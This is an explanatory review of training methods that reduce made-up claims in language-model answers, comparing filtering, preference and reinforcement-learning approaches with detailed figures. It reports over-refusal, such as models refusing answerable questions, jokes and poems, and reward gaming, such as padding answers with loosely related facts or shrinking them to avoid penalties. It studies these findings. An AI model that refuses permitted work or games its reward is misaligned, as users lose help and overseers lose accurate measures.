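A simple example shows how refusals could fall more often on one group than another. Suppose that a model refuses 10% of requests about well-documented people and 60% of requests about others. If 70% of the men in a test are well documented but only 40% of the women, it will refuse 25% of requests about men and 40% of those about women, even if it ignores gender entirely. (These figures are invented.)

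Cheang and colleagues' results make such a pattern plausible. For the least popular subjects, 94% of the model's answers were mistakes that had little to do with the name. Models trained to refuse mistakes of this kind did so 82% of the time, compared with only 33% for models trained to refuse mistakes based on associations, which are more common for popular subjects. Fine-tuning could therefore remove many biographies of obscure people while leaving confident errors about famous ones.

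Many of the biographies lost to refusals would have been mostly made up. Becker and colleagues compared two of their models subject by subject and found that the more cautious one refused almost only when the ordinary one had hallucinated, although it also refused some well-known subjects on WildHalu. For the subjects the ordinary model hallucinated about, a refusal may be better than a false biography.

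Gaps in Wikipedia could add refusals to the training data for questions the model can answer correctly. If a person's article is short, MiniCheck will reject more true claims about that person, and if it rejects every claim, the training answer becomes a refusal. The internal filter may pick up some of this bias from MiniCheck's labels. Newman and colleagues don't report refusal rates by gender or race, so the size of any effect in their models is unknown.

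## Do the gains hold for newer models and other filters?

Newman and colleagues mostly trained and tested each chat model on the same kind of text. Developers usually want a model that learns from a mixed set of requests and then invents less on any subject. In a study that appeared in August 2026, Becker and colleagues tested whether changing the facts in the training answers would produce such a model. They used two newer models, Qwen 3 with four billion parameters and OLMo 3 with seven billion.

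They started from base models, not chat models, so there is no "before" score like Mistral's 29.6%. Each comparison is between chat models trained from the same base model on different versions of the same answers. The original answers come from Open Assistant, a public collection of crowd-written conversations, and respond to 3,468 opening requests on subjects from dark matter to Python code.

### Five versions of the same answers

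Standard fine-tuning uses the human-written answers unchanged. The other four methods alter them:

- FLAME, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the human answer with one that the base model writes itself, and nobody filters it. The base model can't yet follow instructions, so it first sees a few similar requests with their human answers. Requests that need no facts, such as a request for a story, keep the human answer.
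- UNIT splits the human answer into claims, drops those to which the base model gives a low probability and joins up the rest. It comes from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against five passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini then writes a new answer from the supported claims.
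- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and keeps a claim only if the base model can recall it under several differently worded questions. GPT-5 mini does the rewriting.

In Newman and colleagues' terms, Evidence Rewrite uses a model's own text with an external filter, while UNIT and Recall Rewrite use human text with an internal filter. Becker and colleagues didn't test a model's own text with an internal filter, the combination that did best in Newman and colleagues' experiment.

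### The recall rule on one claim

One request is for the capital of Poland in 1640. The human answer is Warsaw, with the added claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. To test this second claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions about it and the base model answers each one twice.

Becker and colleagues write their rule as 2/1/2/1. The first two numbers mean that at least two questions must each receive at least one answer that matches the claim. The last two mean that no more than two questions may receive one or more answers that contradict it. Qwen's base model answered like this:

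| Questions | Their two answers | Match? | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five | One names Warsaw, the other Lwów, Kraków or Lublin | yes | yes |
| The other two | Both name Warsaw | yes | no |

All five questions produced a match, but three also produced a contradiction, one more than the rule allows, so the filter removed the sentence from the training answer. This looks like a mistake, because the claim's new information is the year, and nine of the ten answers gave 1596. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions happened to be easier.

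The rule worked as intended on an answer that said dark matter makes up 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's answers said 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The 85% figure is true, but the model hadn't learned it, so the rewriter removed it.

For Qwen, the rule removed 8,199 claims, about one in five of those that required knowledge. Of the removed claims, 392 had matched at least six of the ten answers, as the Warsaw claim did. Another 1,575 had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers matched. Some of those failures resulted from strict checking, so the filter also discards some facts the model has learned. But it needs no reference text, and processing the whole training set cost about $44.

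### Biographies by Qwen 3

Becker and colleagues asked each resulting model for the same 500 biographies. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published totals and percentages:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
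| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Every method except FLAME reduced the share of claims that were unsupported. Recall Rewrite reduced it most, but the model refused half the requests and produced only half as many supported claims. UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. UNIT is probably better for a reader who can check what the model writes, even though more than half of the model's claims still lacked support.

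Becker and colleagues' comparison of individual biographies lets us separate the effect of refusals from that of better writing. For the 248 people whom both models wrote about, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, so 48.5% were true. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56.3%. If the ordinary model had skipped the people that Recall Rewrite refused to write about, its score would have risen from 36.0% to 48.5% without any change in its writing. Only about eight points of the 20-point gain come from what the Recall Rewrite model says about the people it does describe.

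Most of the refusals were sensible. The ordinary model had written biographies for 248 of the 252 people refused, and fewer than 40% of the claims were true in 224 of those biographies. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. The only refusal that replaced a mostly accurate biography concerned Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil.

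The number of refusals also depends heavily on how many the training set contains. Recall Rewrite turned 302 of the training answers into "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information" because the rewriter judged that too little remained. When Becker and colleagues kept the same filter but included only 100 of these refusals, the model refused 66 biographies and 43.9% of its claims had support. That is slightly worse than UNIT, and the model made about 2,000 fewer supported claims. A stricter rule, which required both answers to match on at least three questions, raised the share to 49.8% with about the same number of refusals. So a demanding recall test seems to improve the text itself, but the large lead in the table comes largely from the extra refusals.

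Filtering helped much less here than it did for Newman and colleagues, who raised Mistral's score on biographies from 29.6% to 69.5% by training it on its own text, selected with an external filter. Their models were trained on thousands of short biographies before the test, while Qwen was trained on general requests and had to generalize to biographies. The methods also ranked differently. Newman and colleagues found that a model's own text with an external filter beat Wikipedia text with an internal filter in six of eight comparisons. For Qwen, both kinds of internally filtered human text beat Evidence Rewrite.

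One likely reason is that the Open Assistant answers contained fewer unfamiliar facts than Wikipedia biographies do. Qwen's base model passed the recall test on 79% of the claims that required knowledge, which leaves less to gain from replacing the human text altogether. The difference in rewriters may also matter, since Recall Rewrite used GPT-5 mini and Evidence Rewrite used the weaker GPT-4o mini.

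Shorter training text didn't always help. Becker and colleagues asked the base model to expand its first attempt before Evidence Rewrite checked it. Without this step, the final model's biographies shrank from about 18 claims to 13, yet the share of claims that were supported fell from 42.3% to 37.8%.

### A weak signal that still helps

UNIT's success is surprising, because its probabilities identify false claims poorly. In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the doubtful claims and trained Llama-3.1-8B to list them at the end of each answer. These lists separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%, where 50% is chance. Even with the best possible threshold, the probabilities themselves would have reached only about 62%.

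Removing the least certain quarter of claims from the training answers still made the model more truthful. This makes sense if the probabilities measure how familiar a claim is, because training on unfamiliar claims can encourage guessing even when they are true. Wu and colleagues also varied how many human-written answers full of specialist facts were in the training set. The share of the model's biographical claims that were true fell from 56.5% with a tenth of these answers to 50.2% with all of them.

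GPT-4o rated the models trained without unfamiliar claims as less helpful, a drop that claim counts alone might not show. It compared the answers for clarity, completeness and insight, and was told to ignore whether they were true. Adding a second set of training answers, chosen for helpfulness, reversed the effect, making the models more helpful and less truthful.

A cruder filter keeps or drops whole training examples. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) reports gains for Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters after keeping the 5% to 15% of examples that best matched their knowledge. It warns that selecting only for quality may favour examples with facts unfamiliar to the model.

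### Other subjects and another model

On WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects, the differences between methods were smaller, but Recall Rewrite came first again. When Qwen was fine-tuned on unchanged human answers, 76.6% of its claims had support, compared with 73.0% for FLAME, 80.1% for Evidence Rewrite, 81.2% for UNIT and 84.2% for Recall Rewrite. Refusals explain less of the gain here, because the Recall Rewrite model declined only 55 of 500 requests. On the 444 subjects that both models described, the share of supported claims rose from about 79% to 84%.

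Some answers improved a great deal, but others got worse. When asked about Monocle3, the ordinary model described a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, while the Recall Rewrite model correctly described software for analysing gene activity in single cells. But the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although all 21 claims in the ordinary model's answer had support. It also said the Pokémon Glaceon has wings, which it doesn't, and made 15 false claims in that answer, compared with the ordinary model's four.

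Errors like these may persist because a model that learns to refuse one kind of guess can still make another. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse when its mistakes had little connection to the subject's name. It then refused only 28% of the time when its mistakes came from real associations with the name.

For OLMo 3, Becker and colleagues compared only Recall Rewrite with standard fine-tuning. The supported share of biographical claims rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals increased from three to 120 and the number of supported claims fell by 30%. On WildHalu, the supported share rose from 77.9% to 82.7%, higher than for any of the developers' own copies of OLMo. The developers' final copy was still better on biographies, at 51.8%. The benefit of Recall Rewrite therefore holds for a second model, but the ranking of the four methods is based only on Qwen.

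The test that varied the share of known claims only partly supports the theory behind these methods. Training only on known claims clearly worked best. But when the training answers contained no known claims, 39.1% of the claims in Qwen's biographies were still supported, compared with 36.0% after training on the unchanged human answers, which contained mostly known claims. The model trained on no known claims wrote shorter biographies, with about 19 claims instead of 28, and its training set included 302 refusals. Length and refusals evidently matter too, so unfamiliar claims can't be the only reason standard fine-tuning does badly.

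### Why did FLAME work in 2024?

FLAME's failure on Qwen conflicts with the results that Lin and colleagues published for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Three groups have now compared human-written training answers with a model's own unfiltered ones:

| Model | Tested by | Biographies, human text | Biographies, own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Lin and colleagues | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Liu and colleagues | 32.7 | 30.3 |
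| Qwen 3 4B | Becker and colleagues | 36.0 | 34.0 |

The groups used different checkers and training sets, so only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared. Liu and colleagues found the same small loss on medical subjects, where the score fell from 69.9 to 67.9.

The most obvious difference is size. A model's own text contains few facts the model never learned, but it does contain guesses, and a small model has to guess more often. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B scored 53.1 on biographies when given five examples, while the 7B version scored 39.1. If many of the claims in a model's own answers are wrong, training on them also rewards confident guessing. This explanation is speculative, because no one has tested FLAME on several sizes of the same model with the same data.

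These results suggest that, for small models, the filter accounts for much of the benefit. Newman and colleagues' unfiltered version was more successful, but it kept only a few randomly chosen claims from each answer, so it also taught the models to write less. Self-generated text isn't necessarily a bad source, since Evidence Rewrite also uses it and did eight points better than FLAME on Qwen's biographies.

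FLAME has a second stage, preference training. For each factual request, the model writes several answers, and a checker with access to retrieved documents estimates what share of the claims in each is correct. The answers with the highest and lowest shares become a training pair, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. Lin and colleagues mix these pairs with others that reward helpfulness. The table shows the effect of each stage on Llama 2 70B's biographies:

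| Training | Score | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| FLAME, first stage | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human answers, then ordinary preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

FLAME's biographies had about one more correct fact and six or seven fewer wrong ones, on average, than those from the ordinary two-stage recipe. But FLAME's second stage made the biographies longer, adding six correct facts and nine wrong ones. For someone who only wants accurate biographies, the first stage alone was better.

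The source of the preferred answers mattered even more than it does in supervised fine-tuning. In a pilot study with the seven-billion-parameter model, when Lin and colleagues marked biographies written with retrieved documents as better than the model's own, the score fell to 23.5, even though those biographies were more accurate. The score was 41.6 when they instead ranked the model's own biographies against one another.

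Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter models independently in 2026. Lin and colleagues never released some of their reward models, and the original judge was no longer available, so Amatya and colleagues used open reward models and a newer judge. Their two-stage FLAME model scored 54.2 on biographies, above the published 47.9, and they conclude that the gain in accuracy reproduces. Their results did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. The judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinary recipe only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study.

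### Teaching the facts first

Filters remove unfamiliar facts from the training answers. Prereq-Tune, Liu and colleagues' method that trains on invented people, keeps such facts but stores them in removable parameters, separate from the parameters trained for writing.

Because the people are invented, one removable set could, for example, contain only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only her birthplace. The request for her biography is the same in both cases, but the correct answer gives the year in one and the place in the other. The writing parameters can't memorise a single answer, so they have to learn to use whatever facts are available.

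Liu and colleagues tested whether this worked by creating two contradictory sets of facts about new invented people. For example, one set made Mira Telka an astrophysicist and the other made her an architect. With either set attached, the model's answers agreed with that set about 95% of the time. With neither attached, it did no better than a model that had never seen invented data. The model had therefore learned to use the attached facts rather than storing them in the writing parameters.

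Compared with standard training on Wikipedia text, the method raised the supported share of claims by about 13 percentage points on biographies, to 45.3%, and by about four on medical subjects, to 74.4%. Multiplying these shares by the number of claims gives about seven supported claims per biography with either kind of training, while unsupported claims fell from 14 to nine. The medical answers stayed at about nine claims each. These gains are smaller in percentage terms than Recall Rewrite's on biographies, but they came without its loss of supported claims.

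GPT-4 wrote the invented biographies, so its style could have caused the improvement. To check, Liu and colleagues trained another model on GPT-4's paraphrases of the real Wikipedia text. That model scored only 34.8% on biographies and 68.0% on medical subjects. More invented data also helped when the model learned the facts first and did harm when it didn't, which is hard to explain by style. They trained for one kind of task at a time, so the method remains untested on a broad mix of requests.

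### False refusals

To find out whether their models refused the right questions, Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench, in which half the questions have no answer. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about an invented concept, and some are ordinary questions with a noun replaced by a made-up one. The rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published results:

| Unanswerable questions use | Unanswerable questions refused, standard → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, standard → Recall Rewrite |
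|---|---|---|
| A false premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| An invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| A made-up noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite caught more of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. Large chat models can also refuse questions they should answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

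Some of Recall Rewrite's false refusals come from avoidable faults in the training data. In one request, the user says that all pizzas are food and that they have eaten no food today, then asks whether they have eaten any pizza. The filter removed nothing from the human answer, yet the rewriter replaced it with a refusal. It did the same with the answer to a request for a joke. Code appears in 31% of the answers that became refusals and 14% of the others.

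The model learned to refuse from these examples. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly for jokes, poems and other creative writing. These refusals explain its entire three-point loss on that test. A rule against refusing when the filter has removed nothing would prevent some of them. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong and colleagues avoid the problem altogether by leaving out a training example when no version of it meets the accuracy target.

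Liu and colleagues also extended Prereq-Tune to teach "I don't know", using invented facts that they had deliberately not taught the model. On short questions, the model declined 86% of those whose answers it hadn't learned, but also 34% of those whose answers it had. An existing refusal-training method did almost as well, at 85% and 36%, so separating facts from writing did little to solve the refusal problem.

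Commercial developers also use refusal data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that training on examples of hedging, refusals and better attribution to supplied text improved factuality scores without harming other results. The report gives no figures and doesn't separate the effects of the three kinds of example, so it doesn't show how many useful answers a model stops giving after such training.

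### Effects on general skills

Apart from the refusals, Becker and colleagues found little damage to other abilities. Averaged across tests of programming, school mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions, the model trained on unchanged human answers scored 69.8, and the four alternatives scored between 68.2 and 69.4. Recall Rewrite lost 2.3 points on mathematics, but it never refused a mathematics problem, and its errors were ordinary slips such as a missing step.

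A chat model can lose more from fine-tuning, because it already has the skills that Becker and colleagues' base models were still learning. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of about four billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers containing new facts from engineering or biomedical texts. Scores on five general tests fell by 28.1 points on average. The typical response to an IFEval request shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, one model replied with a single sentence that began with a capital.

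The models seemed to keep much of their knowledge. Scores fell by an average of only 0.4 points on MMLU, where Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options and the models didn't have to write anything. The damage was mainly to the models' responses, which had come to resemble the short training answers.

InstructReplay prevents most of this by reusing the model's own answers. Before training, the chat model answers 9,600 general requests. While it learns the new facts, a penalty keeps its word probabilities on those saved answers close to the original ones. The average loss fell to 2.4 points, and the models learned as many new facts as before. Applying the penalty to the new factual answers instead, much as self-distillation does, left a loss of 20.6 points.

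Self-generated text again did better than text from elsewhere. In a simpler version without the probability penalty, Shi and colleagues mixed saved answers into the training data. General scores fell by 3.1 points with the model's own answers and by 7.5 with the original dataset's answers to the same requests.

Newman and colleagues' chat models also learned from short texts, and their biographies shrank from dozens of claims to about ten. The models may therefore have lost some general skills, though they were trained with LoRA, which usually does less damage. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, LoRA halved the average loss, to 13.7 points, but the models also learned only a third as many new facts. Replaying general answers during factuality training would be an easy precaution, but it might make the biographies somewhat longer and so less accurate. Shi and colleagues didn't measure unsupported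 claims in long answers.

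## Does training on ranked or rewarded answers work better?

Filtering discards the claims that a model got wrong, so the model never learns from them what to avoid. Some researchers instead score several of a model's answers to the same request, then train the model to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. FLAME's second stage works this way, and reinforcement learning applies the same idea to answers that the model writes during training.

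### Learning from pairs of answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, started this line of work. They chose 355 well-known people and 200 common medical conditions, and set aside 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing. Llama 1, a base model with seven billion parameters, wrote ten short biographies of each remaining person and six answers to each of six questions about every remaining condition. Pairing each answer with every other answer to the same question gives about 13,000 pairs for each task.

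The researchers tried two ways of deciding which answer in a pair was better. One was FActScore, with Wikipedia as the reference text. The other uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama 1 answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of those answers that give the most common answer. If a biography says that Ragna Stolpevik was born in Bergen and 12 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.6. By the published description, it would also score 0.6 if those 12 answers said Stavanger, because nothing checks that the most common answer matches the claim. The score therefore measures how consistently Llama 1 answers the question, whether or not the biography gives the same answer.

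The model then learns from the pairs through *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For a request x with a better answer y₁ and a worse answer y₂, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)) ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability given by a frozen copy made before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better biography while halving that of the worse one, the loss drops to 0.63.

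DPO can learn from two bad biographies because it uses only the difference between them. If 30% of the claims in one are supported and 20% in the other, supervised fine-tuning on the better one would teach the model to imitate a text whose claims are mostly unsupported.

The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters:

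| Version of Llama 2 | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO, ranked with Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, ranked by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with Meta's chat model, DPO with Wikipedia rankings cut the share of incorrect claims by 58% on biographies (from 25.2% to 10.5%) and by 40% on medical questions (from 36.4% to 21.7%). The medical answers also contained more correct claims. Ranking by consistency removed nearly as many errors from the biographies but left them with about six fewer correct claims.

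The 58% and 40% figures come from comparing two separately trained models, because the DPO versions started from the Llama 2 base model. When Tian and colleagues applied DPO to the chat model itself, the share of incorrect claims fell by only 33% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. This is the fairer comparison with Newman and colleagues, who also started from chat models. The number of correct claims stayed at about 20 per biography and nine per medical answer.

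Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training answers and to score the final ones, so the model might have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. They therefore hired people to check answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. These checkers found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the gain was real. The writing became plainer and less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

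### Correcting answers before ranking them

Ranking can only compare answers that the model has written. If the model writes ten biographies of a person and all ten give the wrong birthplace, no pair of them will teach it to leave the birthplace out. Correcting the birthplace may not help either, since the correction could add a fact that the model never learned.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, correct some failed claims and delete others. Their verifier, FenCE, checks each claim against search results and writes a short explanation of any mistake. It is about as accurate as MiniCheck, with 74.7% balanced accuracy on the same ten datasets. When a claim fails, they ask the model being trained whether it is true, false or unknown. They delete the claim if the model answers "unknown" and correct it otherwise. FenCE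 then scores the original and revised answers, and the model trains first on the best ones and then on pairs of answers.

On biographies of 100 people, this raised the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's claims that were supported from 51.0% to 65.4%. Its supported claims per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and its errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. Llama-2-7B-Chat's supported share rose from 38.6% to 55.4%, with almost no change in its number of supported claims. After training, the Llama 3 model also refused more requests about obscure people.

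Llama 3's gain of 14.4 points can be split into four parts using the published comparisons. Tian and colleagues' method, which Xie and colleagues reran, accounts for 7.5 points. Using FenCE to rank the answers adds 2.4, correcting false claims adds 3.5, and deleting unfamiliar ones instead of correcting them adds 1.0. With only 100 people in the test set, that 1.0-point gain could easily be chance. More rounds of revision kept making the training answers more accurate, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round.

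### Rewards that are too generous

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the model writes during training. Checking them all with FActScore was too slow for Kang and colleagues, so they trained a reward model to predict the result. Each of its training labels was a score, with 2 points added for each true fact and 3 subtracted for each false one.

They compared two reward models, both built on Llama 2 7B. The standard one learned from scored answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger model. Those answers contained true facts that Llama 2 had never learned, so this reward model learned to give high scores to details it couldn't judge. The cautious one learned from Llama 2's own answers. When Llama 2 writes about something unfamiliar, it is usually wrong, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar details low scores. The table shows the average share of true facts in the answers of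 the models trained with each:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | Standard reward model | Cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, but the cautious one led to far fewer false ones.

Overrated claims do more harm than underrated ones because training rewards the model for repeating them. A true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, so a claim that is true with probability p earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, and a model should include it only if p is above 0.6. An invented birthplace with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of −2, so the model should leave it out. If the reward model overestimates the chance as 80%, it gives +1 instead, and the model learns to add birthplaces to every biography of an obscure person. Underrating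 a claim, at worst, makes the model omit a true detail.

For example, when asked about the children's puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described Sam as a small yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. After training with the cautious reward model, it called the show a series of short films with puppets. It was right about the puppets, but the show was a television series. The model was asked only for the "premise" of each work, and the published answers are a sentence or two long, so the 80% score doesn't mean that it could write an accurate full plot summary.

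### Rewarding answers during training

DPO pairs go out of date as the model changes, because researchers usually collect them once, before training. In *online* reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and learns from those. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same request and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = reward of answer i − average reward in the group.

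Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards. A penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities limits how much the model changes.

A model under this kind of pressure finds shortcuts. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a model that was asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate but said almost nothing about Wildes. Their reward therefore has three parts:

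reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web search results support, as judged with a faster version of VeriScore. J is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before it answers, first by supervised fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each request, then with either DPO or online reinforcement learning. None of the training was specific to biographies. These are the results for the 183 biographies from the original FActScore study:

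| Training | Share supported | Supported claims | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 10.3 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.5% | 8.9 | 56.5% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 46.6% | 12.1 | 48.3% |
| Supervised, then online | 47.1% | 14.8 | 59.8% |

The online model was no more accurate than the DPO model, since the half-point difference between them is well within chance, but it made more supported claims and the judge preferred its answers more often. The same pattern held on average across six tests, where the judge preferred the DPO model's answers 37.8% of the time and the online model's 54.4%.

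The version in the table sets λ to zero, so it has no separate reward for detail. A version with that reward but without the quality check scored higher on both of the usual measures, accuracy and detail. Across the six tests, 74.5% of its claims were supported, compared with 68.1% for the version in the table, and it made 38 supported claims per answer, compared with 29. But the judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time, because the model had padded them with true but loosely related claims.

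The reward also does little to encourage refusals. A refusal contains no claims and scores nothing on the first two parts. A biography with 3 supported claims out of 20 scores 3/21, or 0.14, on the first part alone, while the judge's preference is worth only 0.1. This may help explain why more than half the claims in the biographies still lacked support. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also note that no people checked the results.

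### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts them and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" also earns 1, and a claim that the pages don't mention doesn't lower the reward.

An all-or-nothing reward removes the benefit of padding. If 5 of 10 claims are right, adding 10 safe, true claims raises the supported share from 50% to 75%, but the reward stays at zero. But it may also teach the model to say as little as possible, because shorter answers are more likely to be free of errors. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a biography with 30 claims has a 21% chance of being free of errors, and one with 10 claims has a 60% chance. The only safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the original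 model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced this penalty to a third of its strength in one test, the model got its rewards by giving short, uninformative answers.

They trained two Qwen 3 reasoning models on real requests from ChatGPT users and tested the alternatives in the same setup. The table shows the share of biographical claims that were unsupported:

| Training | Qwen 3, 8 billion | Qwen 3, 4 billion |
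|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 81.9% |
| Supervised, most accurate of eight answers | 75.3% | 78.9% |
| DPO | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 61.1% |
| Online, all-or-nothing reward | 45.8% | 46.5% |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the larger model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. This is a much better trade-off than Recall Rewrite's on the smaller Qwen base model, where half of the supported claims were lost. However, the claim counts don't show how many biographies the model declined to write.

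On short questions about little-known subjects, the model trained with the new method declined 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, and right answers from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. Its score on a general test of answer quality fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9, while training with the VeriScore reward lowered the score to 42.2. That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the VeriScore version apparently lacked the quality check that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent such a drop.

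Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also give 1 point only if every claim is right, but subtract up to 0.2 if the answer lacks detail. A correct answer with very little detail still earns 0.8, so the penalty is a weak safeguard against short answers. The supported share of Qwen 3's biographical claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the average answer shrank from 16.6 claims to 8.0 and the model refused about 30% of requests. These figures resemble Newman and colleagues' results for Mistral, but the test covered only 100 people, and the gain depended on the training setup and the model. A variant that checked the final answer but not a summary of the model's reasoning reached only 52.2%, and a second model, MiMo-7B, improved from 19.1% to just 27.2%.

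### Rewarding what the model can recall

Another safeguard is to reward a model for including facts it is known to be able to state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, sample eight answers to each question from the base model before training and check the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items, form a checklist. Suppose Stolpevik's checklist has four items: she was Norwegian, was a botanist, studied mosses and studied lichens. A biography that omits the lichens and gets the rest right scores 3/4 for coverage and 3/3 for accuracy on the items it mentions. A small reward model judges every claim in the biography, including those not on the checklist, such as her birthplace, so training needs no searches.

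With a balance of these rewards, the FActScore of Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. Using only the truthfulness reward raised it further, to 69.6%, but made the model too cautious. On a test with a target of 32 supported claims per answer, the model originally reached 66% of the target, compared with 37% after training with the truthfulness reward alone and 68% with the balanced rewards.

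*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) also uses coverage as a reward. It builds a separate list of the information each answer should contain, based on the question and, if there is one, a reference document.

### Supervised training on labelled reasoning

So far, supervised fine-tuning has looked like the weakest option. A study from May 2026 reverses the order. Luo and colleagues argue that a reasoning model should be free to consider doubtful facts but should leave them out of its answer. Their method, Calibration-Aware Generation, teaches this by imitation:

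1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer to each of 5,000 everyday questions.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning, and the step receives the label "reliable" if enough of them have support.
3. GPT-5 revises the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.
4. The model trains on the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer together.

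When it later answers a new question, the model labels the steps in its own reasoning and writes the answer from the steps it labels reliable. The revision raised the share of supported claims in a sample of training answers from 67.8% to 79.8%, which left about a fifth of the claims unsupported.

The table gives VeriScore's F1 for biographies, which combines accuracy with the number of supported claims:

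| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 35.3 | 32.0 | 32.4 | 39.1 |
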